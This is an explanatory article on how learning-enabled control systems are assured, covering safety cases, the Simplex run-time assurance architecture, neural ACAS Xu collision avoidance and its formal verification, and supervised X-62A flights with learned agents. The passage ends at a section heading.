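# How Deployed Learning-Enabled Control Systems Are Assured

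## What does it mean to assure a learned controller?

A learned controller gets some or all of its behaviour from training, on recorded data or in simulation, rather than entirely from rules that engineers wrote. Such controllers now run data-centre cooling, distillation columns, legged robots and robotaxis, and engineers have tried others on balloons, fusion plasmas and aircraft. Most of these machines can damage something or hurt someone, and assurance means giving people good reason to believe that they won't. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines assurance as justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that a system functions as intended.

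A pump fills a tank 100 cm deep. A gauge reads the level once a second, and a controller sets the flow. An engineer could write the controller's rule by hand: slow down above 80 cm and stop at 95 cm. Alternatively, the controller could be a neural network that computes the flow from the gauge reading. Reinforcement learning (RL) would set the network's internal weights by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. The reward might rise while the tank stays nearly full and fall with every unit of electricity used. After millions of simulated seconds, the network may well use less electricity than the hand-written rule. But nobody can find what prevents a flood by reading the weights, because they contain no separate rule like "stop at 95 cm."

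Studying the network on its own doesn't help much either, because each command changes the water level, which in turn affects the next command. A flow that is harmless when the tank is half empty makes it overflow when it is almost full. Engineers call the system being controlled the plant. The closed loop is the controller and plant together, interacting over time. Hobbs and colleagues treat safety as a property of the closed loop that is undefined until the loop includes a controller.

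A safety case sets out the reasons for trusting such a system. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, take their definition from UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A case for a pump in a garden pond therefore doesn't cover the same pump in a chemical works. "Safe" here means free of unreasonable risk, since no activity is free of all risk. Favarò and colleagues concede that safety cases are naturally prone to confirmation bias, because a developer can assemble one after the fact from the favourable findings. Their own paper is a developer's account, as is much of the public record on deployed learned controllers.

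How much a safety case has to show depends on how far the system has progressed toward routine use. A controller in routine service is used daily, one in a field trial runs the real system for a limited time, and a prototype has never been in operational use, however well it performs in simulation or the laboratory. If the pump network ran the real tank for one supervised afternoon, it has had a field trial, but that afternoon is weak evidence of how it would perform over ten years, including nights and weekends.

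### Two forms of guarantee

Safe reinforcement learning (RL) refers to RL methods designed to satisfy a stated safety constraint. Some come with a formal guarantee, a mathematical proof that a property holds in every case that the stated assumptions cover. These guarantees take two main forms, which differ greatly in how useful they are to the tank's owner.

One form bounds an average. The designer puts a cost on bad moments, say 1 for each second that the water stands above a 95 cm mark, and requires

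E[sum of costs] ≤ d

where E is the average over all the ways a run could go and d is the budget. Training then looks for the controller that earns the most reward within the budget. With d = 2 and runs of one day, the water may spend two seconds a day above the mark on average. Ninety-nine clean days and one day with 200 bad seconds meet that budget exactly, which is why a bound on expected cost is a poor fit for rare disasters.

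A bound of this kind assumes that the plant's current state and the command it receives determine fixed probabilities for its next state. The algorithm doesn't need these probabilities as input, because it can estimate the average cost from sample runs. It does need enough runs, taken either from the plant the controller will operate in service or from a faithful simulator. If demand for water changes in winter, the average cost changes too, and the old bound no longer applies.

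The other form covers every moment of every run. It keeps the state of the plant inside a safe set for every disturbance within an assumed bound. To see what "safe set" means, suppose that the controller can change the speed at which the water rises by at most 0.1 cm/s in each second. If the water is rising at 2 cm/s, the pump needs 20 seconds to wind down, and the level climbs another 20 cm in that time. A tank at 85 cm and rising at 2 cm/s has not overflowed, but nothing the controller does can now prevent it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the constraint set, which holds all the states that break no rule at present, from the safe set, which holds states from which the system will go on obeying the rules for all time under a particular control law. With h for the level and v for its rate of rise, the tank has

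- constraint set: h ≤ 100
- safe set: h ≤ 100 and, while the water is rising, h + v²/0.2 ≤ 100

The extra term is how far the water rises during a full wind-down. The mathematics is the same as in their example of a car heading for a wall. A proof has to establish forward invariance, which means that a state that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

Disturbances shrink the set. If swings in supply pressure can slow the wind-down by up to a fifth, the climb from 2 cm/s could reach 25 cm, and v²/0.16 has to replace v²/0.2. A set that holds against every disturbance within such a bound is robustly invariant. The guarantee needs no probabilities, but it does need a model of how the plant responds to commands, a trustworthy measurement of its state, known limits on what the pump can do, and a bound that the real disturbances never exceed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees based on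 the model are invalid where the real system departs from it significantly. They also warn that the methods for finding invariant sets do not generally scale to complex systems with many variables. The tank has only two variables, while a walking robot has dozens. Even when these methods do find a set, they add, it may be much smaller than the largest possible one.

### The Simplex architecture

Neural controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees, as Hobbs and colleagues note, but run-time assurance can provide a safe-set guarantee without a proof about the network. It adds a trusted monitor, which checks what the learned controller is doing and switches to a simpler fallback controller in time to keep the system in the safe set.

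The best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, was developed because manufacturers were afraid to change their control software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a line manager who refused a better production process because the last change to the control code had shut down the line and cost thousands of dollars. They wanted engineers to be able to install new control software on a running plant even if it had bugs. A new module first ran on live data with its output monitored but not used. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members inserted bugs of their choice into the control software. According to the paper, new software could improve control but never make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture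 for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a system for chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

If a neural network replaces the buggy upgrade, little else has to change. In the simplest version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor does the following at every time step.

1. It reads the current state of the plant and the learned controller's command.
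2. It uses the model to predict the next state under that command.
3. If the predicted state lies in the set from which the fallback can still keep the system safe, it applies the command.
4. Otherwise it applies the fallback's command.

Suppose the tank's fallback is to wind the pump down at the full rate, and that there are no disturbances. The level is 79 cm, rising at 1.8 cm/s, and the network commands the largest possible increase. The model predicts that one second later the level will be 80.85 cm, rising at 1.9 cm/s. A full wind-down from there would peak at 80.85 + 1.9²/0.2 = 98.9 cm, so the monitor allows the command. The network then commands the same increase again. The model now predicts 82.8 cm and 2.0 cm/s, with a peak of 102.8 cm, which is above the rim. The monitor discards the command and winds the pump down. If the fallback stays in control, the water comes to rest at 98.9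 cm.

The proof that this works does not depend on the network, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. The system starts inside the safe set. The monitor passes a command only if the next state will also be in the set. Otherwise, it applies the fallback, which never takes the system out of the set. The system therefore stays in the set at every step.

The controller under supervision can also be a person. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a patient who presses a button for more morphine after major surgery. No one can verify the patient, yet the infusion pump has to be certifiably safe whatever the patient does. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others. He also cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal flight controller should keep the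 aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller, which Boeing based on the control laws of the older 747.

Some designs change the controller's command less than a switch does. An active set invariance filter looks for the safe command closest to the one the controller gave. At the moment Simplex would slow the pump by the full 0.1 cm/s, such a filter would need to slow it by only a little over 0.04 cm/s.

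### What Simplex requires

The short proof rests on three requirements: a sound monitor, a fallback that works, and a switch that comes early enough.

A monitor is sound if it never passes a command that takes the system out of the safe set. If the tank's gauge sticks at 60 cm, the monitor will pass almost any command, even if its logic is flawless. Hobbs and colleagues describe how designers dealt with this problem in Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters that takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. A failed navigation sensor must not make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground, so separate hardware and software tests look for such failures. Too many false alarms are also dangerous, because they can lead pilots to turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would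 probably be enough.

The fallback needs only a simple, verified way to maintain or recover safety, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), and does not have to do the learned controller's job. Stopping the pump is enough if overflow is the only danger, but not if the tank feeds a boiler that must not run dry. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers may have the fallback fly a safe circling path.

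Sources disagree about how much must be proved about the fallback beforehand. The traditional design requires a verified fallback. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) (CPS are cyber-physical systems, computers that control physical equipment) drops that requirement and relies on checks at run time. Hobbs and colleagues explain how this can work. The monitor accepts a recovery path only after checking it all the way to a safe end, and if the fallback later fails to produce a new path, the system follows the last good one. This protects against a badly written fallback but not against physical failures that change how the plant responds. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design may not work after such a failure. If a valve half seizes, for example, the tank's 20 cm of headroom may no longer be enough.

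A monitor that checks only the present state, once a second, can react up to a second late. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common remedy of shrinking the safe set by a margin based on the fastest possible change of state and the length of the time step, and switching as soon as the state leaves the smaller set. For a tank that never fills faster than 2 cm/s, the margin for a one-second step is 2 cm in level and 0.1 cm/s in rate. A learned controller that takes too much processor time could also delay the fallback until it is too late to help, so Sha and colleagues suggest giving the safety software higher priority. Sha also includes protection among the things to verify, meaning that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the simple controller. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved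 real-time embedded system safety*, warn that even formally verified protection at the application level is exposed to errors in the operating system and the microprocessor.

Designers decide separately when to return control to the network. The traditional design never returns it, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The version proposed in that paper allows the return and retrains the network while the system runs. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also returns control once the system is safe and stable. Rapid switching back and forth can wear out valves and motors, so designers often build in some delay.

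### What can carry a safety argument

Simplex is one of several ways to support a safety case. Another is a proof that the network itself never commands a flow that leads out of the safe set. The case can also rely on an override and fallback, either a Simplex monitor or an interlock, which is a separate trip that shuts equipment down at a fixed limit whatever the controller commands. On the tank, the interlock could be a float switch that cuts the power and slams a valve shut, which is hard on the pipes but quick. Testing and operating statistics can also support the case, such as simulated floods, weeks of comparing the network's choices with the old controller's, or years of service without a spill. So can limits on use, such as running the network only while the tank is less than half full. (For road vehicles, the approved conditions of use are called the operational design domain.) The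 case can also rely on human oversight, with an operator who hears an alarm and takes over.

Most real systems combine several of these, and a list of safeguards does not show which ones the safety claim depends on. The way to find out in each case is to ask whether the safety claim would still hold if a given element were removed.

Suppose that the tank has a network trained under an expected-cost bound, a Simplex monitor, a float switch and a night operator, and that the claim is "the tank will not overflow". The claim still holds without the expected-cost bound, because the monitor works the same way for a badly trained network. It also holds without the monitor, provided that the float switch is fast enough. Without both the monitor and the float switch, it depends on a bound that only limits average cost and an operator who may not be watching. Two safeguards that are each sufficient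 will both look dispensable if they are removed one at a time, so the analysis must also remove them together. Which safeguards matter also depends on the claim. If the owner needs a tank that neither overflows nor trips its float switch every hour, the quality of the training matters again. Hobbs and colleagues intend run-time assurance to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

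## Did proofs make the neural version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system safe to fly?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it takes the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories to its own aircraft, the ownship. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The designers stored these decisions in a large table of scores. They and other researchers trained neural networks to replace the table, and the networks became one of the most popular test cases for mathematical proofs about neural networks. The proofs settled some narrow questions about single advisories. They did not show that the aircraft stay apart, and a later analysis found encounters in which they don't.

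Even a perfect neural version of ACAS Xu would provide only part of the safety case for a drone flight. The European standard for ACAS Xu treats collision avoidance as a last resort, according to a summary by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. Before collision avoidance is needed, a separate function warns the remote pilot early enough to stay well clear of other traffic, and on instrument flights the pilot coordinates with air traffic control.

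### How a table became 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state for every present state and advisory. They put a large penalty on near mid-air collisions and small ones on disruptive alerts. Dynamic programming then works backwards through the encounter and gives every advisory a in every state s a score:

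Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, which is negative for a collision or an alert. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities P, and the maximum is the score of the best advisory a′ in each state. The penalty for a collision therefore also lowers scores in earlier states from which a collision is likely, and in those states a turn gets the best score.

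A state has seven components: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Dividing these into steps gives 120 million grid points, and scoring five advisories at each point gives 600 million scores. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the storage needed at over 2 GB, even after the designers had thinned the original table by a factor of 180. Older avionics computers could hold less than 120 MB. Newer hardware could easily hold the table, but certifying that hardware is slow and expensive.

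Julian, Kochenderfer and other co-authors had already proposed a neural replacement in 2016. They trained this learned controller by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. The table supplied the correct scores for each state, and an algorithm adjusted the network's weights to reduce the error. The network is a compressed copy of a policy that engineers had already optimised, so, unlike with most learned controllers, they can compare its output with a reference answer at all 120 million grid points.

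The best and second-best advisories often have nearly the same score, so even a network that copied the scores closely could swap them. When trained with ordinary squared error, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% by penalising errors more heavily when they made the best advisory look worse or a worse one look better.

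Their first network needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. They then split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each had six hidden layers of 45 units, and together they ran slightly faster than the table. (The set that later researchers tested has 50 units per layer and takes up less than 3 MB.)

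The first set of 45 networks was less safe than the table. Over 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.846 in 10,000 with the networks and 1.472 with the table, an increase of about a quarter. Julian and colleagues found two causes. One was a penalty that created sudden jumps in the table's scores, which a network of this size reproduces badly. The other was a set of adjustments that the live system makes to the scores, which changed the table's advisories much more than the network's. After they fixed both, the probability fell to 1.451 in 10,000.

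The final networks had 21 fewer near-collisions than the table in 10 million encounters, which better supports calling them about as safe as the table than calling them safer. They also reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. Kochenderfer had helped to develop the ACAS X logic, so this was largely the developers' own test. Julian and colleagues acknowledged that simulating even millions of states could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and they pointed to formal methods as a possible route to certification.

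### What Reluplex proved

The networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which of these two states every unit is in, the network reduces to linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can handle. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to try in turn. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to avoid trying most of them. Julian and Kochenderfer were among the co-authors.

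To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that breaks it. A toy network, for example, has one input x, two hidden ReLU units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output y that adds them. The property is that y stays below 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and repairs one violation at a time. It first sets y to 0.5, which forces the first hidden unit's output to 0.5. That unit's input is still zero, so its output no longer equals max(0, x). Reluplex fixes this by raising the input to 0.5, which makes x 0.5. The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs zero. Every constraint is now satisfied, so x = 0.5 breaks the property, and Reluplex has found it without having to assume which units were on.

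When x is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second outputs zero, so no input in that range can make y reach 1.1. Ruling out every such input proves that y stays below 1.1 over the whole range. Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, only when repeated repairs to that unit fail. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

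Katz and colleagues checked ten properties this way. Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and flying almost straight at the ownship, with both aircraft moving at 960 feet per second or more. It requires that "clear of conflict" is never the preferred advisory. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks it applied to, in a total of 28,156 seconds, or about 11 minutes per network.

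| Property, in short | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| 3. Close and head-on: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Close behind a slower intruder: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
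| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
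| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Katz and colleagues decided that the violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, an input on which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to copy, and they planned to retrain the network to remove it. Retraining changes the weights, so every proof about that network would have to be run again. A Simplex monitor avoids the need to rerun these proofs.

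Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes in the input could alter the advisory. At two of five arbitrary test points, a change of 0.05 was enough. At the other three, the solver found no such change even at 0.1.

Reluplex's proofs could be unsound because the solver used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, which introduces rounding error. The solver periodically measured the accumulated error and reset itself if the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues state that these precautions increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee that the results are sound.

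Solvers have become much faster since the original runs, which took from seconds to days, with some never finishing. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists solving times for individual ACAS Xu problems, many of them under ten seconds. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the organisers gave competitors 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property.

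The ten properties, though, are still those from 2017. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with bounds on the probability of an unsafe output, but each output is still a single advisory. It also defines "unsafe" in what it calls property 2 as a preference for "clear of conflict", whereas Katz and colleagues' property 2 forbids giving that advisory the worst score. The difference would matter a great deal in a safety case, but it may hardly matter to people who build solvers, since they mainly need a hard problem on which to compare tools.

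### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Property 3 shows how little a single advisory can affect the outcome of an encounter. At the speeds it covers, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they close from 1,800 feet apart to 500 feet in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by about a dozen feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will have a near mid-air collision whichever advisory the network issues. Passing the property therefore doesn't keep the aircraft apart, though it is a sensible check because a network that failed it would be badly wrong.

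The networks' behavior during the minute before is what matters, and it has to be analyzed in the closed loop, where successive advisories may come from different networks among the 45.

Researchers working on the tables had already accounted for the aircraft's motion. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues studied the version of ACAS X intended for large aircraft with pilots. They modelled continuous movement together with the discrete advisories, determined the relative positions and speeds from which an advisory is safe under precise assumptions, and verified the result with a theorem prover. Nobody could prove that an advisory always prevents a collision, because two aircraft that meet head-on may already be too close for any flyable manoeuvre to help. Katz and colleagues suggested, as future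 work, combining this approach with Reluplex to check that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.

In 2022, researchers attempted a closed-loop proof for the networks over the full range of speeds and approach angles. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that followed every advisory instantly and turned at exactly the right rate, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed, all of which favoured the system.

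1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. At first the steps were 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then receives only a finite number of different inputs, so it is enough to run it on each one, with no need to reason about ReLUs.
2. Start from the collisions. Divide all the states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other into small regions, 1,267,200 in all.
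3. For each region, work out where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory. Keep only the earlier states in which the network would in fact have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat. If no earlier states remain, the region is unreachable. If a path leads back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the networks' range, an encounter that begins there ends in a near-collision.

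Paths found this way come from the rounded system, so the researchers replayed them on the original networks without rounding. Within about a minute, they found cases in which the original networks also allowed a near mid-air collision.

In one case the aircraft start 61,462 feet apart at the same altitude. The ownship is flying at 114 feet per second (78 mph), and the intruder is approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second (750 mph). The ownship has already cleared the intruder's path, and if it flew straight on, the intruder would pass about 4,250 feet away. For seven seconds the networks advise "clear of conflict". Then, with the intruder still more than 54,000 feet away, they command a weak right turn. They keep commanding right turns, almost all of them weak, for the rest of the encounter, which brings the ownship back into the intruder's path. After about a minute the aircraft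 are 254 feet apart, a near-collision that would not have happened without the system.

An intruder at 750 mph is unusual, and many of the other cases also paired a slow ownship with a very fast intruder. But the researchers also found a near-collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second (266 mph). In that case, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right just as the intruder's relative bearing passed directly behind the ownship. At that point the bearing value jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, although the aircraft have hardly moved, and the researchers thought this jump was the likely cause.

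These findings are consistent with the developers' simulations, which had put the risk at about 1 in 7,000 encounters with noisy sensors, but they show that some of the collisions come from the advisories themselves. They also show how much random testing can miss. The researchers simulated 150 million random encounters at the same altitude, again with perfect sensors, in batches of 1.5 million. Each batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average, but none in the whole 150 million involved an intruder slower than 927 feet per second.

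Researchers proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft carrying it flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. To rely on that proof, an operator would have to fly with the rounding built in and never let the aircraft drop below 680 mph, far faster than most drones can go. For one fixed pair of speeds, 200 and 185 feet per second, the proof took about a minute, while an earlier method had needed 227 hours of processor time for a simpler system at those speeds.

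The researchers did not run the original table from the same starting states, so it is unclear which collisions came from the compression and which from the table. In one case, an ownship flying at 140 feet per second turns as soon as the intruder comes into range, and the intruder still passes within 310 feet. A table with the same range would have given no earlier warning. Even a network that matches its table perfectly can lead an aircraft into a collision if the table does. The jump in bearing looks more like a network problem.

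### The adopted standard and the hybrid proposal

The standard the industry adopted is built on the tables. RTCA (2020), the American organisation that develops avionics standards, published it as DO-386 on 17 December 2020. The first volume sets minimum performance standards for ACAS Xu equipment, and the second describes the design of the algorithms. RTCA's minutes from that September list a Federal Aviation Administration official as co-chairman of the committee, which met jointly with its European counterpart. The European edition, EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. I* (2020), covers aircraft with a wide range of sensors and performance, and engineers have to read it together with DO-365, the broader standard for detecting and avoiding traffic. In sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021), Sagetech, a company with seats on both of the committees responsible, welcomed the document as the first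 minimum standard for unmanned aircraft flying with ACAS Xu.

The published safety evidence for the table-based design comes mainly from simulation and flight testing. Katz and colleagues cite 1.5 million simulated encounters as part of earlier certification work, and researchers have also used adaptive stress testing to search ACAS X simulations for likely failures. Julian and colleagues report a successful 2014 flight test of ACAS Xu on Ikhana, a NASA unmanned aircraft. That test took place two years before the first paper on the neural compression, so it is not evidence that the networks are safe.

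None of the papers discussed here reports a neural version of ACAS Xu in service. Katz and colleagues call the networks an early prototype, and Julian and colleagues noted in 2018 that no one had ever used a neural network in safety-critical certified avionics.

The lookup tables are part of the ACAS Xu standard, so anyone who wants to certify a neural version has a reference to meet. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, a 2021 proposal by Damour and colleagues, argues that the ten Reluplex properties have no explicit link to the standard and are not enough for certification. It proposes proving that the network makes the same decisions as the tables, and using the tables wherever that proof fails.

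Their method divides the input space into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table. For each box, they compute every advisory the network could issue anywhere inside it and every advisory the table allows there. The network passes if the table allows every advisory it could issue. In flight, a checking module finds which box the aircraft is in. If the network passed in that box, the system uses the network's advisory. Otherwise, it switches to a safety net, a small extract of the original table that covers only the failed boxes. This resembles a Simplex design, except that the monitor enforces agreement with a table rather than a safe set of physical states.

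A fast approximate tool settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower exact solvers, including Reluplex, needed another 48 to 63 hours for the rest. Damour and colleagues trained their own networks on the complete table and encouraged overfitting, because they wanted to reproduce the table rather than generalise from it. This shrank the safety net to about 4 kB for one of their networks, compared with 974 kB for the network from the Reluplex work. At 24 bytes per box, those sizes correspond to roughly 170 and 40,000 failed boxes out of 304,000.

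Those 304,000 boxes cover only aircraft at the same altitude, with the ownship fixed at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. Covering all the speeds would take nearly 37 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds by noting that they are the worst case most of the time, and that the decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. This simplification is risky, because the two speeds were very different in most of the collisions found in 2022. In the one described above, the intruder was almost ten times as fast as the ownship.

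If the equivalence proof covered every speed and altitude, it would support the claim that the compressed system is no worse than the approved one. The claim that the aircraft stay apart would still rest on the simulations, flight tests and operating rules behind the table. Damour and colleagues don't treat the table's approval as sufficient. Their safety argument, which has about 120 elements, includes an explicit challenge to that assumption, which they answer with further simulations comparing the two designs. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* turns arguments of this kind into reusable patterns for an industry standard on machine learning that aviation committees were still writing at the time.

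*Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* proposes using reinforcement learning to learn a better policy instead of compressing the table. The policy would take more sensor inputs, have more possible manoeuvres and cover encounters that involve several aircraft. It might avoid collisions that the table causes. But because it would be meant to differ from the table, agreement with the table could no longer be the test of whether it is right.

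## How were learned controllers allowed to fly real aircraft and spacecraft?

Engineers have flown learned controllers in real aircraft and spacecraft that could survive a bad controller, usually because something simpler could take over. They did not rely on proofs like those for ACAS Xu. NASA took this approach in the 2000s with a modified F-15 whose neural networks kept learning in flight. When engineers simulated damage such as a jammed tail surface, the networks added corrections to the conventional control laws. The pilot could switch the networks off and fly on the conventional laws alone.

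The flights since then have also been field trials, and some lasted only minutes. The best-documented flights were on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has used for more than two decades to test experimental flight controls.

### Dogfights in the X-62A

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to develop software that could fly a fighter in close combat. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers loaded their agents into the X-62A in early December 2022 and tested them in several flights over a few days. In September 2023 the agents flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, trained its agents by reinforcement learning in millions of simulated dogfights a day.

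The X-62A had protection against faulty controllers long before it carried a neural network. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot, who can also disconnect the controller at any time. This is close to the Simplex architecture, with a person as the final fallback. The 2022 upgrade gave the aircraft enough computing power for machine learning but left the trips unchanged. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, who described the learned agents as "completely unproven robots", called keeping the trips "hugely important".

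Gray said that every test had been "low risk", by which he meant no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. In Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance*, a panellist from the defence company Anduril said that airworthiness risk is rated high for almost any unmanned aircraft, and especially for the ACE demonstrations. He expected that to continue until someone writes new criteria. The two men were probably rating different risks. Gray was talking about a flight with the trips and a safety pilot on board, while airworthiness reviewers have to judge how far the aircraft and its software can be trusted under existing rules.

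The trips keep the aircraft within its own limits, but in a dogfight it must also avoid another aircraft. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* lists "knock-it-off" criteria for breaking off the fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an Air Force press release (Kohler, 2024), reports nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting, which leaves a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a wrong turn. Much of the protection against a collision therefore had to come earlier, from testing the agents in simulation and from flying defensive manoeuvres before head-on passes.

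Shield AI tested each agent first in simulation, then connected to real aircraft hardware on the ground, and then in supervised flight. To be ready for live flight, an agent was expected to win more than 90% of the fights it began on the offensive and lose fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. These criteria measure combat skill, and a skilled agent can still be dangerous. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rules against overloading the airframe. The teams added structural limits before the live flights. Pilots then found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, so the company's engineers added a range-based limit on closing speed to the training.

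They made changes like this between sorties. Kohler counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Engineers sometimes loaded a new agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, or after take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Nobody could have repeated a full safety analysis of each agent at that pace. The frequent changes were tolerable because the trips and the safety pilot's switch did not depend on which agent was flying.

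### Did the pilots have to step in?

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never used the switch during the dogfights, and Hefron told reporters that they never had to take control during the earlier flights either. (Kohler counts 21 flights in total, but Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 before the dogfights began.) In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft during a mock engagement, and FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

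This record is less informative than it sounds. A safety trip takes control from the agent without anyone touching the switch, and neither Kohler nor Hefron gives the number of trips. Even with no trips, 21 flights without an intervention are statistically compatible with an intervention rate as high as 13% per flight, and that calculation assumes the software stayed the same throughout. The accounts also come from people who took part in the programme or worked for its sponsors, and Hefron declined to say who won the dogfights because the results were classified.

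The flights were also simpler than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face non-cooperative adversaries.

The Air Force has since dealt with the first of those gaps. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes HAVE HEAT, a programme in which agents used live infrared sensor data to intercept an airborne target in April 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put a third-party agent on the aircraft and tested new rules meant to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by the operator. Kohler doesn't explain how those rules work.

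An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to take over. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* credits a flight of one such aircraft with proving "a multi-layer safety framework".

### A mathematical override on a fighter jet

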